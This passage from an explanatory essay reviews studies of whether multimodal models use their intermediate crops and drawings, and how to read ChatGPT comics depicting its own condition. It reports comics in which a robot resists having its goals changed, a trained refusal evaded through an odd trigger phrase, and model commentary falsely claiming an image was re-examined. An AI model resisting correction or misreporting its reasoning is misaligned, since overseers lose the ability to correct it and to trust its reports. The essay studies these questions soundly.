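| Wrong crops | −1.05 points | −1.64 points |
| Mistake in the text | −13.09 points | −8.20 points |

Both effects of the textual mistakes were statistically significant, but neither effect of the wrong crops was. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignored their crops. However, the comparison was more likely to show an effect for text, because the inserted mistake always pointed to one of the question's wrong options, while a misplaced crop might show a patch of sky and suggest no answer.

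The researchers also checked by hand and found that the crops supported the answers in 54 per cent of cases for DeepEyes and 37 per cent for Pixel-Reasoner, although both models answered almost nine in ten questions correctly. A careful viewer would often have found nothing in these crops to justify a correct answer.

Liu and colleagues left the text in place when they changed the crops, so a model could still rely on what it had already written. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, removed this limitation by returning random crops while the model was still working, which let it react to them. They tested six models, again on V\* Bench:

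| Model | No crops | Requested crops | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |

The wrong crops barely affected the first three models, a failure that Wang and colleagues call "Calling Without Looking". Accuracy collapsed in the other three. These models often detected that the crop wasn't the one requested and made another request, and Mini-o3 reached its request limit in 85 per cent of cases. Forcing the models to answer at that point recovered some accuracy, but it stayed well below normal.

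Half of these models plainly did use their crops, so it is too broad to say that models ignore them. Whether a model ignores its crops can also vary with the questions. On another set, random crops lowered Pixel Reasoner's score by 15 points.

### Drawings that help, decorate or harm

Some models draw the whole image themselves. In *Sketch, Don't Paint*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested one of these, ThinkMorph, by making it continue without the image it would have drawn. Its accuracy on mazes fell from 72.2 to 24.2 per cent. Accuracy changed by at most 2 points on two kinds of jigsaw, on a set of questions about photographs and on a set about bar charts. On V\* Bench, accuracy rose from 58.1 to 64.9 per cent without the drawing. The researchers call the drawings causal in the first case, decorative in the second and harmful in the third.

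In some cases, a reader can tell that a drawing was decorative from the order of the transcript, without running an experiment. In 41 per cent of the problems in one of the jigsaw sets, ThinkMorph's output gave an answer before any drawing, and the final answer was the same 98 per cent of the time. The drawings in the other 59 per cent were mostly decorative too, but the order of the transcript didn't reveal it.

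Knowing the task isn't enough to tell whether a model's drawings help it, either. On V\* Bench, ThinkMorph did better without its drawings, but a related model, Bagel-Zebra-CoT, scored 52.9 per cent with its drawings and 40.3 per cent without them.

How polished an image looks is not a reliable sign of how much it helps the model. ThinkMorph normally refines each drawing over 49 steps, but on the mazes, rough drawings made in eight steps worked about as well. The remaining steps mostly improved the texture. On V\* Bench, the rough drawings did less harm than the polished ones.

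Lu and colleagues' results also show a weakness in tests that use wrong images. On the questions about photographs, ThinkMorph's score fell by only 0.3 points when the drawing was left out, but by 8.3 when it was replaced with random noise. A drop in accuracy with a wrong image may therefore mean that the image disrupted the model's answer, rather than that the model relied on the correct image. This could explain some of the losses in See2Think's 3D scenes. Testing without any image as well would help to separate the two explanations.

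### Training models to use their images

Liu and colleagues trace the problem to training that rewarded models for including crops, whether or not the crops showed anything useful. They trained a model with an extra reward, given only if a second model could answer the question from the crops alone. The reward was larger for smaller crops, since otherwise the model could return the whole photograph.

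In the researchers' own check, the new model's crops supported its answers 70 per cent of the time. Wrong crops now lowered its score by 3.7 points, a statistically significant drop but far smaller than the 17.8 points it lost to mistakes in the text. The training improved the crops more than it increased the model's reliance on them.

In *How and What to Imagine?*, Yang, Sikarwar and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model's answers depend on the images it draws. Their model drew a panorama that combined two views of a scene, and they hid the panorama before the model answered. After ordinary training, hiding it made no difference. They trained another version with restricted access to the original views, so that it would rely more on the panorama. Hiding the panorama from this version greatly reduced its accuracy, but only on questions that involved measurement, such as which of two things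 is wider.

### What a person can tell from the image

All these experiments test whether the model uses the image, not whether a person reads it correctly or can tell a drawing the model used from a decorative one.

Collins, Bolton and colleagues (2026), in *SketchVLM*, come closer to testing readability. Their system lets a model explain its answer by drawing on the user's picture, for instance by tracing the path of a falling ball. An AI judge given only the drawing worked out GPT-5's answer 95.5 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro's 94.2 per cent. Collins and colleagues take this as a sign that users can reliably check a model's reasoning from its drawings.

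A drawing can convey a model's answer clearly without showing how the model reached it. In one falling-ball test, the judge recovered GPT-5's answer from 99 per cent of the drawings, but only 70 per cent of the answers were right. Of the 100 GPT-5 drawings that the researchers inspected, 44 showed the ball passing through a wall or moving in some other impossible way. Three people rated the drawings for quality, but they didn't have to work out the answers from them. Collins and colleagues warn that users may trust incorrect sketches too much.

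*Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* (2025) describes a small human study of a model that marks a region of the picture at each step of its reasoning. Participants judged that 72.8 per cent of the marks were in the right place. They rated the marks' helpfulness at 3.81 out of 5 when the place was right and 2.26 when it was wrong. Participants evidently noticed many of the misplaced marks, but they did not assess whether the marks influenced the model's answer, and even a mark in the right place may have had no influence.

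The closest test of that question used text rather than images. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked people which steps in a model's written reasoning had influenced a later step. Participants were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Even on questions where people largely agreed, the majority's answer was right only 42 per cent of the time.

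Images could be easier to interpret, since a crop at least shows which part of the photograph the model selected, but they could also be harder, particularly if the model has developed drawing conventions that people don't know. The model's commentary may not help. Tartaglini and colleagues cite research in which models wrote that they were re-examining an image but did not do so.

A prediction test could show whether people understand how these images affect a model's answers. Researchers would show people a question, the intermediate image and the model's answer, and ask whether the model would have answered differently without the image. Experiments like Lu and colleagues' already provide much of the data needed to score these predictions, but each run would need to be repeated several times to separate the image's effect from chance.

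## Comics in which a chatbot depicts itself

Researchers tested intermediate images by removing them and checking whether the model's answer changed. That test doesn't apply to a comic that a chatbot draws about its own life, because the comic isn't a step towards an answer. Such a comic also deals largely with feelings, which nobody knows how to verify in an AI system.

OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) announced on 25 March that GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, had a built-in image generator. A day later, Mowshowitz's *Fun With GPT-4o Image Generation* (2025) collected popular examples, some under the heading "Existential dread". One user had requested a "multi panel manga on your condition – be honest". This prompt combined a dramatic format, a hint of hardship and a demand for honesty.

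### The same question in three formats

In April 2025, Daniel Tan and the pseudonymous researcher eggsyntax published *Show, not tell*, a research note on the forum LessWrong. They had GPT-4o answer the same questions in ordinary text, as an image of typewritten text, and as a comic. They concluded that GPT-4o was more opinionated in images than in text, because some of the images expressed sadness or resistance that the text answers didn't.

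In later comments, eggsyntax wrote that the two of them had been conservative and marked some ambiguous pictures as no different from the text.

### Three explanations

One explanation is that the images show dispositions that training suppresses in text. Developers use people's ratings to shape a chatbot's written answers, and this may discourage it from claiming to have feelings. An OpenAI employee apparently said that the company had done little or none of this training on image generation, though eggsyntax called the remark "pretty far from direct evidence". If this explanation is right, the sadness should appear in every kind of image, even plain ones, and written answers should stay calm in any format.

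The second explanation is role-play. A model asked to draw itself has to portray a character, and many robots in fiction are unhappy. If this explanation is right, the mood of the comics should change when the prompt suggests a different character.

Caleb Biddulph, a commenter on the note, proposed a third explanation, that comics tend to involve drama and surprise. If so, a comic script written as text should be about as sad as a drawn comic, and a comic about something trivial should also be dramatic.

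Sadness in the typewritten images would count against the simplest version of Biddulph's idea, since those images had no panels or cartoon robots. But a typewritten page may suggest a letter or a confession, which have their own conventions. Biddulph therefore asked GPT-4o to write comic scripts and handwritten notes as text, to see whether the format would bring out the emotion without an image. The results were mixed, and eggsyntax replied that the follow-ups had "left me less certain of what's going on here".

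As a further check on whether comics are generally more dramatic than text, eggsyntax proposed asking for both on neutral subjects, such as what would happen if someone picked up a toad or if Paraguay exported less to Albania. In a quick trial, two results seemed to support the idea and another may have counted against it. Diagrams would be a better test because few people expect them to be dramatic, and eggsyntax agreed when someone suggested them.

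### Can images show what text hides?

The suppression explanation works only if training on text leaves images largely unaffected, and there is evidence that this can happen. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) taught a model to draw feet when given the odd phrase "secondary balance units". They then trained it, in text, to refuse requests for pictures of feet. It refused 89 per cent of requests in ordinary words but only 24 per cent of those using the odd phrase, and it could still draw feet.

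The same paper shows that text and images can also disagree when nobody has suppressed anything. When ChatGPT-5 reproduced famous film posters from memory, its images failed about 6 per cent of the items on a checklist, while its written descriptions of the same posters failed 45 per cent. One description gave Harry Potter a wand, but he holds a sword on the real poster. OpenAI presumably had no reason to train the model to conceal the sword. So when a chatbot draws a sad robot and writes a calm answer, the difference alone isn't evidence that something has been suppressed in the text. Aerni and colleagues could also compare both versions with the original poster, which is impossible with a chatbot's feelings.

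Looking inside a model might help. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, studied three open models that produce both text and images. They gave each model 100 pairs of inputs, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and averaged the differences in its internal activity. This gave them a direction, *v*, which they added to the activity, *h*, while the model was generating something new:

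*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Changing the size and sign of α made the output happier or sadder. Directions derived only from text also worked on images, and vice versa. On average, these transferred emotion directions had 95 per cent of the effect of directions derived from the same kind of output.

Researchers could use such a direction to test for suppression in an open model by measuring the model's activity along it while the model calmly answers a question about being shut down. High activity for sadness during a calm answer would support the suppression explanation, provided that a question about shutting down some other program didn't produce the same activity. Measuring it while the model drew a comic would be less informative, because a direction derived from sentences about sad people would probably also be active for any sad figure, including a cartoon robot in a story.

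### Two counts of the same four comics

Tan and eggsyntax also asked GPT-4o about having its goals changed. One reader of the note described four comics on this theme. In two, the robot agreed to the change, in one it said "Wait", and in the last it intervened after learning that the new goal was to eradicate mankind. eggsyntax counted three of the same four as resistance.

They disagreed partly because the speaker was often unclear. Comics normally identify the speaker by the tail of the speech balloon, and eggsyntax found that the model mixed up who was talking. Suppose a balloon legibly reads "We should keep the old goal," but its tail points between a robot and an engineer. If the robot is speaking, the comic shows resistance. If the engineer is speaking, it may show a robot that goes along with whatever people decide.

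The comic about eradicating mankind is hard to classify even if it's clear who is speaking. Many people would see a robot with decent values, but eggsyntax argues that developers will mostly want to change a system's goals when those goals are bad, so a tendency to resist is worrying even if the goals it protects in an experiment are good. Two people could agree on everything that happens in the comic and still count it differently. With only four comics, whether most of the robots resisted depends on how one or two such cases are classified.

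### What the account adds

Tan and eggsyntax couldn't reproduce some of the emotional comics that had become popular online. Personalisation is a likely reason, since ChatGPT can draw on a user's custom instructions and on memories of earlier conversations, so the same prompt can produce different pictures in different accounts. People also tend to post their most striking results, and viewers don't see the instructions behind a comic or the duller attempts the user discarded.

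Personalisation mattered even more in January 2026, when a new prompt, "Create an image of how I treat you", spread on X. Firstpost's *How overworked is your ChatGPT* (2026) describes pictures of chatbots buried in paperwork or chained to computers, and calls the results "eerily accurate". Semana's *La pregunta incómoda que más le estarían haciendo a ChatGPT* reports a Spanish version that asked how ChatGPT felt about its treatment and added "be honest". It also reports that people with a more personal bond with the chatbot usually got more melancholic pictures, but gives no figures. The same pattern could arise if those people had talked to ChatGPT about sadder things.

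Some users tried the January prompt with ChatGPT's memory turned off and no custom instructions. They got a cosy scene of a robot with a human friend, although ChatGPT had no record of how they had treated it.

The sociologist Mark Carrigan tried a similar request that month and described the results in *Ask ChatGPT to generate an image of how you have treated it* (Carrigan, 2026). He called the first picture "utterly generic". ChatGPT explained its smiling robot and gentle gesture as signs that Carrigan treated it as "a companion in thought". Carrigan then told ChatGPT that it could be truly honest and asked for another image. This one showed a person with narrowed eyes watching a small robot surrounded by question marks, and ChatGPT explained that Carrigan was intellectually demanding.

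Both explanations were fluent and full of personal detail, and Carrigan suspected that the first was a rationalisation after the fact. Like a caption, such an explanation gives one meaning to a picture that could have several. The details may well have been true of Carrigan, since ChatGPT could draw on their past conversations. But accurate details about a user are evidence of what the system has stored, and don't show that it has feelings about that user.

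These anecdotes about newer versions of ChatGPT don't come from controlled comparisons of text and images, so they can't show whether the gap that Tan and eggsyntax found still exists.

### Checking the parts that can be checked

Some of what a chatbot puts in a comic about itself can be checked. Mills (2025), in *AI Self Portraits Aren't Accurate*, looked at two gloomy examples from ChatGPT. In one, the chatbot sighs "ah, another jailbreak attempt", as though worn down by people trying to trick it. In the other, it complains of "too much input constantly". Each conversation ran separately, with no memory of what other users had typed, and the only input was the conversation itself, so both comics, though easy to read, misdescribed the system's situation. ChatGPT later gained more memory of a user's own past chats, but not of other people's.

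Mills thinks the gloom is simply the most predictable continuation. ChatGPT receives a list of rules from its developer before the user's message, and a comic about an AI that has to follow strict rules will naturally be ominous. When Mills told it to remember how cool it was not to feel pain, the comic's mood changed, as the role-play explanation predicts. But a person with depression might also draw something cheerful if asked, so the change doesn't rule out a persistent low mood.

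Mills argues that if the comics were accurate, the internal patterns associated with misery should also be active when ChatGPT proofreads an email. Mills doubts that they are, because ChatGPT is usually cheerful. Commenters objected that nobody had measured this, and one compared the cheerfulness to that of customer-service staff, who have to sound happy whatever they feel. The objection is fair, and Mills conceded that the post hadn't proved AI systems aren't sad. But the post does give good reasons not to treat the comics as evidence that they are.

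A consistent self-portrait isn't much better as evidence. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Sees Itself as a Smiling Brown-Haired White Man* reports that the AI researcher Daniel Paleka asked GPT-4o to draw itself as a human in manga, comic-book and tarot-card styles, and got the same kind of man each time. Paleka suggested that OpenAI might have chosen a default person to avoid depicting real people, or that the man might be an inside joke or a product of the training data. None of these explanations would require the model to have any information about itself.

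The image generator may also exaggerate emotions. In *I Prompt, it Generates, we Negotiate* (2025), a study of people making visual stories with AI, one participant asked for "wistful contemplation" and got something closer to generic sadness. Another found that the AI depicted crying and rage well but the states in between poorly. If GPT-4o has the same weakness, a prompt for mild reluctance could produce a crying robot.

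### Genre is a convention too

People rely on conventions to interpret whole pictures as well as single signs. Newspaper readers know that a cartoon of a finance minister drowning is a comment on the economy, whereas a news photograph of the same scene shows a real emergency. They have learnt the difference from years of seeing both kinds of picture.

A viewer can correctly identify the robot, the chains and the tears in a chatbot's comic, read every speech balloon, and still mistake the comic for testimony, a sincere report from someone in a position to know. Clearer drawing wouldn't prevent this, because the viewer has understood everything in the drawing but is wrong about what kind of picture it is.

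People publish truthful memoirs as comics, so the format alone doesn't settle the question. Readers trust a memoir because they believe its author lived through the events and means to report them. With a chatbot, both beliefs are doubtful. Tartaglini and colleagues found that models seemed to have little access to their own associations with hearts and triangles, and reporting a feeling would probably take more self-knowledge. Adding "be honest" to the prompt makes the comic look more like testimony but doesn't give the model any new access to itself.

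Viewers can make the same mistake with text. The News International's *ChatGPT's 'fake goodbye' trend goes viral* (2026) describes a TikTok trend from autumn 2026 in which people told ChatGPT they were about to delete the app, and it replied with personal farewells that mentioned dates, events and shared habits from its memory. Some viewers took one of these videos literally, and its creator, Alexandra Cross, later explained that it was "a TikTok trend". Cross could explain the video because she had made it and knew why, whereas a user who asks ChatGPT what its comic meant, as Carrigan did, gets more generated text.
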